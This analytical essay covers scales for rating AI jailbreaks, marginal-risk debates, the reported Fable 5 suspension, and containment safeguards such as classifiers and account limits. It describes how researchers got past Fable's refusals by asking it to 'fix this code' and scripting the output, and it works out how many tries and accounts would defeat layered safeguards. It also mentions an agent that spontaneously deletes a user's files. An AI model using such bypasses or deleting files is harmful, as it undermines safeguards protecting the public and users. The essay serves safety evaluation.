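Anthropic published the first of the new scales, a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after an incident that had made Claude Fable 5 temporarily unavailable. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both scales cover only jailbreaks for cyberattacks, and they have nearly the same four axes.

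| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity (July 2026 draft) | Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain: 0 for nothing beyond existing tools, 4 for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Capability gain: 0 for nothing beyond existing models and tools, 3 for abilities similar to those of a model without safeguards |
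| How widely it works | Breadth: 0 if it works on a single vulnerability, higher as it covers more targets and tasks | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Effort to use it | Ease of weaponization: higher as the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | Ease of deployment: 0 if an expert must steer it, 3 if a novice can run it automatically with little effort |
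| Effort to find it | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Result | The sum of the axes gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Severity (the first two axes) plus likelihood (the other two) gives a rating from low to critical |

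The CJS draft assigns CJS-0 to any jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, regardless of the other axes. For other jailbreaks, the sum of the axis scores gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if the company has no fix in prospect, if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another open finding, or if one particular output is dangerous enough by itself, even when the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Under that last provision, a cyber equivalent of the tester's finding could receive a high level whatever its sum, even though the prompt works only 4 times in 10,000.

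Each level on Anthropic's CJS scale is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safe behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless example of a database attack, like those in common tutorials, is CJS-0.

A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it occurs. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* notes that it received a CVSS score of 10.0, the highest possible. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw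 and the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, even though the flaw is still as damaging on any machine that has it.

The Forum's framework also starts from capability gain. According to Tom's Hardware, the gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the remaining scores, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't be rated serious just because it is easy. The company still handles a jailbreak that scores zero through its ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

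Neither scale has a separate axis for failure rate. Anthropic's first outline of its criteria, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, came closest. It rated ease of weaponization low if the jailbreak needed skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it worked on the first or second try. But an attacker who needs 2,500 attempts on average can leave a script running overnight, provided the company doesn't suspend the account. It may be harder to tell the one good answer from the thousands of useless ones. The CJS draft accounts for that difficulty under capability gain, which it rates lower when a user needs expertise to pick out the outputs that work.

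### The missing measure of exposure

Neither scale measures exposure. Breadth and scope count the kinds of attack a jailbreak works for, and discoverability measures how easily an attacker can get the technique. None of these depends on how many people have an account, so a jailbreak would get the same rating on a model with twenty vetted testers as on one with a hundred million users.

A severity rating also leaves out the systems a model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from the same jailbreak of a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft similarly recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

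A third scale, *Jailbreak Evaluation* from the AI bug-bounty program 0DIN, comes a little closer to measuring exposure. It combines the shares of vendors and models a jailbreak affects, the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works on several companies' products puts the failure within reach of more people. But 0DIN counts products rather than users or attempts, so a niche model and a very popular one could carry equal weight.

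Leaving exposure out of a shared scale makes sense because two companies can compare their ratings of a jailbreak only if the ratings don't depend on how many customers each company has. But the omission becomes a problem when a company uses the rating to decide whether to release a model. Releasing to a small group, capping the number of tries and disconnecting the model from sensitive systems all reduce the danger, but none of these measures would change the rating unless it also made the technique harder to find or use. A company that based its decision on the rating alone would therefore have little reason to adopt them.

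One remedy is to record exposure beside the severity rating, including the expected number of tries, how many people will have access, and what the model can operate.

### Scoring the example

The Forum's framework can show how much a rating depends on its assumptions. It wasn't designed for weapons that kill people directly, so applying it to the tester's prompt means assuming that its four questions carry over from cyberattacks. The remaining assumptions are these:

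- Capability gain is 3, because a successful answer is as useful as one from the same model without safeguards, and no existing tool offers the same help.
- Capability scope is 0, because the prompt works for one kind of attack and the tester couldn't adapt it to others.
- Ease of deployment is 1, because someone with a fair amount of knowledge has to read through the answers to find a good one.
- Ease of discovery is 1, because the tester found the prompt with ordinary tools but needed skill and several days.

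Severity is then 3 out of a possible 6 and likelihood is 2 out of 6, for a total of 5 out of 12.

If somebody posts the prompt on a forum after launch, with a script that runs it repeatedly and sorts the answers, deployment and discovery both rise to 3. Severity stays at 3 and likelihood goes from 2 to 6, so the total becomes 9, even though the company hasn't changed the model. A team that scores a failure four days before launch should therefore use the scores it will probably have some months later, once people have had time to share the prompt.

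If attempts rose from 5,000 a month to 5 million, neither total would change, but the company would expect 2,000 successes a month instead of two.

The 3 for capability gain is also debatable. The tester got usable help, but a specialist might judge that a determined person could have assembled most of it from published sources. That would cut the gain to 1 or 0, and at 0 the jailbreak would fall outside the serious ratings. A 0 for capability scope makes sense for a cyber jailbreak that works against only one website, since the damage is limited to that website, but it may be too low for a jailbreak that helps with only one kind of mass-casualty attack.

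### The trouble with adding and ranking

Critics of such scales object first to adding the scores, because this treats every one-point step as equal. The step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3, and a step in discovery may not be worth the same as a step in capability gain.

0DIN's formula can score one jailbreak above another that an attacker would surely prefer. It weights the share of vendors affected at 0.25, the share of models at 0.15, adaptability at 0.3 and the quality of the answers at 0.3, then multiplies the sum by ten. In 0DIN's own example, a jailbreak that affects most vendors and models and gives answers of 80 per cent quality scores 6.95. One that affected every vendor, model and subject but averaged only 5 per cent quality would score 7.15.

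Defenders can answer that adding scores is sometimes correct. If each step on an axis stands for the same multiple, say ten times as much, the scores behave like logarithms, and adding them amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. Expected harm is calculated by multiplication, so a sum of such scores would roughly approximate it. ISO 26262 works approximately this way. Its exposure class E2 covers situations that take up less than 1 per cent of driving time, E3 covers 1 to 10 per cent and E4 covers anything above that, so each class is about ten times the last. Anthropic likewise describes its overall levels as logarithmic in spirit. The rule that stops the scoring at zero capability gain also fits multiplication, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, whereas in a plain sum the other axes could make up for the zero.

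The defence works only if someone has checked how large the steps are. In the example, posting the prompt raised the Forum's likelihood score by four points. That would make an attack 10,000 times as likely if each point meant a factor of ten, which seems far too much, but 16 times as likely if each point meant a doubling. A company could make quite different decisions depending on which reading it used, and it can't tell from the score alone which is right.

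A second criticism is of tables that plot likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and label each cell low, medium or high. Many organizations use them, and the Forum's two subtotals would fit into one. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found that a typical table can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than a tenth. It can put hugely different risks in the same cell, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

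A simple grid can produce that last error. Suppose it rates a risk as high only if the likelihood is above 1 per cent a year and the severity is above 100 deaths. A hazard with a 1.1 per cent chance of killing 110 people is then rated high, with an expected toll of about 1.2 deaths a year. A hazard with a 0.9 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people is rated only medium, though its expected toll is 90 deaths a year.

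Cox also showed that the tables do worst when severe hazards tend to be unlikely. They can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This is a concern for AI developers because they train their models hardest against the most dangerous requests, so the failures that get through will often be both very severe and very rare, like the one in the example.

Assessors also disagree, as Microsoft found with DREAD. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they rated some metrics inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68 per cent gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than they had before. A scale that is a few weeks old will probably be no more consistent at first, since CVSS has long specifications, training courses and many years of worked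 cases behind it.

Most people in that survey knew about the problems and still considered CVSS useful. Their position is reasonable, since a team without a scale will still rank its findings, but by instinct or by who argues most forcefully, and nobody will be able to check the ranking afterwards. With written scores, two people who disagree can see that they agree on three axes and differ on ease of discovery, which they can then test.

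Coarse bands are also less of a drawback when the inputs are coarse. If q could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, reporting the expected number of deaths to two decimal places would imply precision the estimate doesn't have. But this is a reason to use coarse estimates more than a reason to use ratings, because a range such as "0.24 to 24 deaths a year" shows the uncertainty just as well and keeps its units.

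Some of the inputs can be measured directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the cost of a jailbreak and reports that the most resistant models cost at least 240 times as much to attack as the least resistant one. On a scale from 0 to 3, their scores could differ by at most three points, which would hide the size of the gap. A cost in dollars can also be compared with what a particular kind of attacker is likely to have. The hardest targets would cost at least $14,200 to jailbreak, which might deter a bored teenager but is unlikely to deter a well-funded group.

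Ratings are most useful for prioritizing fifty findings or quickly telling another company that a new jailbreak is serious. A launch decision also requires the number of tries, a measured failure rate, a list of what the model is connected to, and an acknowledgment of how little anyone knows about q. Resilient Cyber expects most organizations to skip this extra work with jailbreak scores, as they did with CVSS.

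## The view that only the added risk should count

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new can't get a serious rating on either of the new scales, however easy it is to use. Some people would apply the same rule to the launch and count only the marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the model adds compared with not releasing it. Suppose the hypothetical team finds that anyone can already get the help in the tester's report, in the same detail and with less effort, from a model that a rival released last spring. Delaying the launch would then prevent very little harm, because attackers could use the rival's model, and it would keep the new model from everyone who wants it for something else.

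The expected-harm formula includes every success on the company's model, or 24 a year in the example. To estimate the marginal risk, the team has to leave out successes by people who would have got equally good help elsewhere. If those make up nine in ten, the release adds 2.4 successes a year. If 1 success in 1,000 leads to an attack, the chance that the release causes an additional attack is about 0.24 per cent a year, compared with 2.4 per cent when every success is counted.

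Nobody can observe what those people would have done without the new model, but the team can find out whether other models can do the task.

### Running the same task on other models

The team would give other models the tester's task, not only her exact prompt, because a wording that gets past one model's refusals may fail on another that would have answered a plainer request. Testers therefore need to be free to look for the easiest way to get each model to do the task, with the same time and budget for each.

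The comparison should include the company's previous model, the best models that rivals sell, and the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy. Open-weight models matter a great deal because users can remove the refusals and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Techzine notes that people can already run unlocked models on their own hardware, without an internet connection or safeguards.

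A rival model's refusal of the first request is only weak evidence that the model is safe. The UK government reports that, after two years of testing, its AI Security Institute had found every system it tested vulnerable to some form of bypass, although protection varied between companies. Also, if the rival model fails at the same rate as the new one, a tester who makes only 100 tries will probably see no failure and may wrongly conclude that only the new model is dangerous. She would need about 7,500 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

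Specialists would then grade the answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose an open-weight model never refuses and gives usable instructions in 1 answer in 50. An attacker would need 50 tries on average with that model and 2,500 with the new one, so the release adds very little risk. But if the open-weight model's answers always omit a step that most amateurs can't work out on their own, and the new model's four successes include it, the release adds most of the risk, even though both models would count as having "helped" on a simple checklist.

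### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A public dispute over marginal risk began in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with strong safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that models of this class had reached a threshold where they "present significant risks".

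Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They were testing the newly released model, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the exact date Amazon first contacted Anthropic is uncertain.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report, describes the simple technique in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable to review code for security issues, using open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and then, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it,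 so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that he had scheduled for another reason. He then spoke to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic replied that other models could do the same thing, but the officials were not persuaded. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check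 its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied that standard to every company.

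The company then ran a comparison like the one described above and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the flaws that Fable had found during Amazon's tests. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

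The Commerce Department let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at Amazon's technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, but according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the government accepted Anthropic's argument about other models.

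### What the two sides compared

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave the official reason for the controls. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

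David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, wrote on X the day after the suspension that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He also rejected the company's description of the jailbreak as minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported his view that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic denied that Amodei had refused and said the first call had included no details of the problem.

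The government also made a marginal-risk argument. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Both sides compared Fable with what was already available, but Anthropic looked at the answers Amazon had obtained, while the officials looked at the abilities behind the safeguards.

Most outside experts who commented agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris argued that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that any attempt to block them would make the model worse at fixing bugs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, writing that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could review code in a similar way. The signatures are weaker evidence than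 their number suggests, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. The signatories could judge from experience what other models did, but not what the researchers had got from Fable.

The evidence favours Anthropic on the answers in the report, but it is less conclusive about what else the technique might have produced. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, so it isn't surprising that other models could find them too. A more demanding test would use "fix this code" on software containing flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and Anthropic's published comparison doesn't cover that case. There is some reason to think the technique would not have achieved much more. The newsletter writer mtslive points out in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* that one careful prompt may get one forbidden answer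 past a classifier, but that avoiding detection is much harder during a long, autonomous takeover of a network, where Mythos has its greatest advantage over other models.

All this happened after launch, when withdrawing the model disrupted people already using it. A team that finds a jailbreak four days before launch has to answer the same question about other models, but it can run the comparison before customers depend on the product. That would be wise, because "other models can do it" is less convincing when a company first says it in reply to an ultimatum. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, so earlier approval doesn't guarantee that officials will accept the argument later. The team could also work on a fix while the comparison runs. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would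 never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

The behavior the tester found would be harder to defend than what Amazon found, because programmers need help repairing code every day, while hardly anyone has a legitimate need for help with a mass-casualty attack. The marginal-risk argument for launching would have to rest on the benefits of the model's other uses.

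### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have written versions of this argument into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

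If every company followed that clause, nobody could start a race to the bottom, because each would have to wait for someone else to release a dangerous model first. But a single company that doesn't follow it can lower the standard for the others. The clause would be little help to the hypothetical team, because it would have four days to confirm that a rival's protections were worse and then announce that it was relaxing its own.

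Anthropic's policy had a similar provision until February 2026. The company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In the current version, competitors' conduct still affects when Anthropic must delay a model that could automate AI research.

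Anthropic also considers what other companies' models can do when deciding what Fable's cyber classifiers should block. The classifiers are meant to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic puts flaws that other models can already find in a lower-risk category, and blocks many of those requests only as a precaution. As rival models improve, more of the flaws Fable can find will move into that category.

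### A baseline that keeps moving

Critics worry that nothing in this view stops small added risks from accumulating. Suppose the world has a 1 per cent annual chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth. Every developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than those already released. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6 per cent a year, even though no single release looked reckless at the time.

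Sometimes a moving baseline reflects real progress. Anthropic's hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak loses its rating over time partly because scanners now detect the flaw. But instructions for a weapon can become widely available without anyone developing a defence against it. The rating of a jailbreak that provides those instructions would also fall to zero, even though the world had become more dangerous.

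A company can guard against this by measuring from a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. A developer could eventually withhold help that people can get from any open-weight model, and defenders of the marginal view would question whether that protects anyone.

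Counting only the added risk is also misleading when several companies offer the same dangerous help. If two models are equally useful to attackers, withdrawing either one would prevent almost no harm, since attackers would switch to the other. Each company can therefore correctly report an added risk near zero, even though withdrawing both models could prevent a great deal of harm.

Defenders reply that a company can decide only about its own model, and that withdrawing alone would hurt its customers without protecting anyone. But if no company can solve the problem alone, that is a good reason for a rule that binds all of them. The June controls covered one company, and Moussouris asked whether the government would now control every American model, since the others had fewer guardrails than Fable and almost all of its capabilities. Controlling every American model would still not reach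 foreign or open-weight models. She wrote for Luta Security in July that China's model makers had kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models while Fable was unavailable. These are fair criticisms of a restriction on one company, but they don't show that the combined risk is acceptable.

### Convenience and scale

A release can add risk even if every fact in the model's answers is already public. Finding scattered sources, recognizing the reliable ones and putting the steps in order all take time and skill, and a model that does this work may help people carry out an attack they would otherwise have given up on. The added risk depends on the user. mtslive judges that Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM 5.2, another AI model, in the hands of an amateur, but that a hostile state with hundreds of hacking experts would gain far less from using Mythos instead of GLM 5.2.

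A popular chatbot also reaches people who would never set up an open-weight model on their own machine. In the example, the team might have assumed that nine in ten successful users could get the same help from an open-weight model. If only half of all successful users would set one up, the release adds 12 successes a year instead of 2.4. The comparison tests would not show this, because professional testers can easily use either model.

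People who hold the marginal view can accept all of this, since convenience and reach are part of what a release adds. They would ask the team to measure both, for instance by giving novices the same task with different tools and comparing how far they get. They can also point out that a company's own service has a safety advantage over a downloaded model because the company can monitor how people use it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. If someone needs 2,500 tries on average to get an answer, the company has many chances to notice, but it would have none if that person used an open-weight model at home. This advantage depends on how well the monitoring works, which the team would have to test separately.

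### Who chooses the comparison

A developer that wants to launch can make its model look harmless by choosing an easy task, counting a rival's vague answer as equivalent to its own model's precise one, or comparing the model with one it knows is unusually permissive. Techzine agreed that the Fable jailbreak was minor but noted that Anthropic had tested only a handful of models. Anthropic also chose the models and published the results itself, and the only known outside reader of Amazon's report was someone the company had asked for an opinion.

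The usual remedy is to have someone else repeat the test. That was fairly easy with the Fable finding, because bug-fixing is routine and any security researcher with access to GPT-5.5 or Kimi could try something similar. It would be much harder with the tester's prompt, which the company can't responsibly publish. The team would have to give the prompt to a government laboratory or another trusted evaluator, preferably after agreeing on which models to compare and what would count as equivalent help. Four days may be enough to run the prompts, but probably not to arrange this too.

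If the team finds during its comparison that a rival's model gives the same dangerous help, it should tell the rival, which may then fix the problem. That fix would raise the marginal risk of the team's own release, because attackers would have one fewer alternative. A team that justifies its launch by pointing to a rival's failure therefore has to rerun the comparison after the launch and be ready to act if the alternative disappears.

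### Failures that nobody chooses

The argument about alternatives assumes an attacker who could use another model instead, but a spontaneous failure involves no attacker. When the office agent deletes files it should keep, the user wasn't looking for a model to delete them. Other companies' agents may delete files too, but that doesn't make this user's loss any smaller. If a rival's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the same month as OpenAI's, Hugging Face would have had to deal with two break-ins.

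It is still useful to compare the model with what already exists, but the comparison should be with whatever the customer would otherwise have used. The office agent deletes the files 1 time in 20 when the disk is full and the instructions are vague, which produces about 50 failures in ten million sessions a month. If the company's previous agent deleted them 1 time in 10, it would produce about 100 failures in the same number of sessions. Withholding the new agent because of this failure would then leave customers worse off.

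That holds only while the amount of use stays the same. If the new agent is good enough to attract 30 million sessions a month, it will produce 150 failures, more than the old one did. Whether those extra sessions increase the total harm depends on what they replace. Some people will switch from a less reliable agent, while others will hand over work they used to do carefully themselves.

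## The view that a flawed model can be released if the failure is contained

Even if the release would add real risk and four days is too short to repair the model, the hypothetical company could still launch on schedule. It would have to limit who can reach the failure, how often they can try and how far the harm can spread. People who favour containment accept that the model will still have the flaw at launch, but they want evidence that the flaw will do very little harm.

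### Why contain a failure instead of removing it

No model resists every jailbreak, so Anthropic and OpenAI combine several imperfect safeguards to make jailbreaking harder. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks take so much time and effort that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

A single success may also be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI worries less about one answer getting past one biological or chemical safeguard, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with several steps. At the example's failure rate, someone who needed 20 good answers would need 50,000 tries on average, as many as the company in the example expects from the whole public in ten months. But OpenAI calls the need for repeated help a hypothesis, and the argument is less reassuring if one usable answer to the tester's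 prompt covers the hardest step.

Limited use can also reveal problems that tests miss. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards within two days of its launch, although a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Amazon's jailbreak was much narrower than a universal one. But a small release is unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If the hypothetical company admitted 1 per cent of its users for a month and they made 1 per cent of the expected tries, those 50 tries would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing the failure at least once. The company would learn more about how many people type such prompts and how many harmless requests its classifiers block.

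### What each measure lowers

| Measure | What it does | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool or feature | Takes away something the model could do damage with, such as access to a company's servers | Exposure |
| Classifier | Blocks dangerous requests or answers | Exploitability |
| Vetted access | Reserves the riskiest functions for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked | Exposure |
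| Limit on repeated tries | Caps how many attempts an account can make in a given time | Exploitability, because an attack takes longer |
| Account suspension | Shuts out a user whose requests form a worrying pattern | Exploitability, because an attacker has to start again |
| Monitoring that halts a task | Stops an agent partway through a harmful action | Severity, if it acts in time |
| Staged rollout | Admits users in groups, with time to look for problems in between | Exposure, until the last group joins |
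| Rollback | Withdraws the model or restores the previous version | Exposure, from then on |

Vetting also lowers q, the chance that a successful try leads to an attack, because the people who pass are less likely to want to hurt anyone. That matters because q is the number the company can't measure. Vetting can still fail, since an outsider may take over a trusted customer's account. OpenAI includes that possibility in its threat model and requires individual members of its cyber-defence programme to turn on stronger account security before they get the extra functions.

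Halting a task works best against spontaneous failures. If a monitor stops the office agent after it has deleted ten files, the customer has a nuisance instead of a disaster. Halting helps much less with the tester's prompt, because once the answer is on the screen, the rest of the harm happens where the company can't see it.

A rollback can't retrieve an answer already given either, but it can be fast. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone within hours when the US government imposed its export controls in June. But a company first has to notice the problem, and if it expects two successes a month among 5,000 tries, it may not notice either of them.

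### The safety margin

A classifier has to separate requests it should block from those it should allow, and it makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals do as well as criminals
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
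- benign uses, such as debugging

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block everything in the first two categories. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk requests and some benign ones, and these extra blocks serve as a safety margin. If a jailbreak misleads the classifier only slightly, the user gets a response to a request within that margin, which is very unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

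Safeguards that contain a failure also block some harmless requests. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9 per cent of the biological requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of benign requests, compared with 1 per cent for Sol. Anthropic softens the effect by passing a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. It said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

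The margin is also likely to shrink, because customers complain about blocked requests but the company gets no comparable feedback when a block prevents an attack. Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and said it hoped to narrow the restriction. It later changed the biology classifier to stop far fewer benign requests while keeping a margin. That may have been a sensible correction, but a company that launches with a known failure because its margin is wide should reconsider the failure whenever it narrows the margin.

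### Account limits and a classifier in the example

Suppose the hypothetical company suspends any account after 100 tries like the tester's. The chance that one account gets the help before its suspension is 1 − 0.9996^100, or about 3.9 per cent. An attacker who wants a 95 per cent chance needs about 7,500 tries, or about 75 accounts. An organized group could probably manage that, but it would be a lot of trouble for one person, and the company would have many more opportunities to notice.

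The limit's effect on the monthly total depends on how many tries each person makes. If 500 people make ten each, nobody reaches the limit and the company should still expect two successes a month. If five people make 1,000 each, the limit cuts 5,000 tries to 500 and the expected successes to 0.2. People who try hundreds of times are presumably more likely to mean harm than those who stop after ten, so the limit may reduce the danger more than it reduces the number of successes.

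A classifier that stops 99 per cent of the successes would by itself cut the expected number from 2 a month to 0.02, or about one every four years. With both the classifier and the account limit, each account's chance of success falls to about 0.04 per cent, so an attacker would need about 7,500 accounts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

These figures hold only if the classifier's errors are independent of the wording the attacker chooses. The 99 per cent figure probably comes from a large set of test prompts, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random from that set. A disguise that fools the model is also more likely to fool the classifier if the company trained both on similar examples. Attackers will also reuse and share whatever gets through, so after a few months most serious attempts may use the few wordings the classifier handles worst.

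Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that see the same prompts:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is zero, only the product p₁p₂ remains. In the example, p₁ is 0.0004, and p₂ is 0.01 if the classifier would let through 1 in 100 of the same prompts. A ρ of 0.05 raises the chance that both fail from 4 in a million to about 1 in 10,000, so the company should expect both to fail about every two months instead of every four years. With these failure rates, ρ can't exceed about 0.2, and at that level the classifier would miss every dangerous answer the model gave.

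### Do real safeguards fail together?

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two older, small open models. They used the results for each safeguard alone to estimate how many attacks would get through the full set. Wherever the measurements were precise enough to compare, more attacks got through than they had estimated. The strongest safeguard, a classifier, cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74 per cent to 3 per cent, but let through 19 per cent of another kind. A company that advertises a classifier as 99 per cent effective therefore needs to say which attacks it was tested against. The safeguards on today's leading models are probably much stronger, but their developers have the same reason to test them together.

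Layers that work differently seem to share fewer weaknesses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent, and 5.2 per cent got past both, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Fixed rules that searched the text for patterns missed 13.4 per cent alone, but only 1.3 per cent got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

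A company can gain more from a somewhat weaker layer of a different kind than from a second AI judge. But fixed rules aren't enough on their own. The rules in Yang's experiment missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous actions in a collection they hadn't been written for. Nobody in the experiment was adapting to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

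OpenAI applies this idea in biology, where it trains Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their errors less correlated. In the example, the company's account suspensions could be a different kind of layer because they respond to a pattern of requests over time. But if the company counts only the attempts its classifier flags, a wording that fools the classifier won't count toward suspension either.

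Correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. With a ρ of 0.05, the classifier in the example would still stop about three quarters of the dangerous answers, which is well worth having but much less than the 99 per cent the company expected.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how a company can offer one model at two levels of access. In April 2026, Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In the month before the June launch, it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

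The public got Fable 5, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to train competing models on its answers. Cyber defenders got Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version that lacks the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber ones. Dividing access by subject means that researchers vetted for biology don't also get a model without cyber safeguards.

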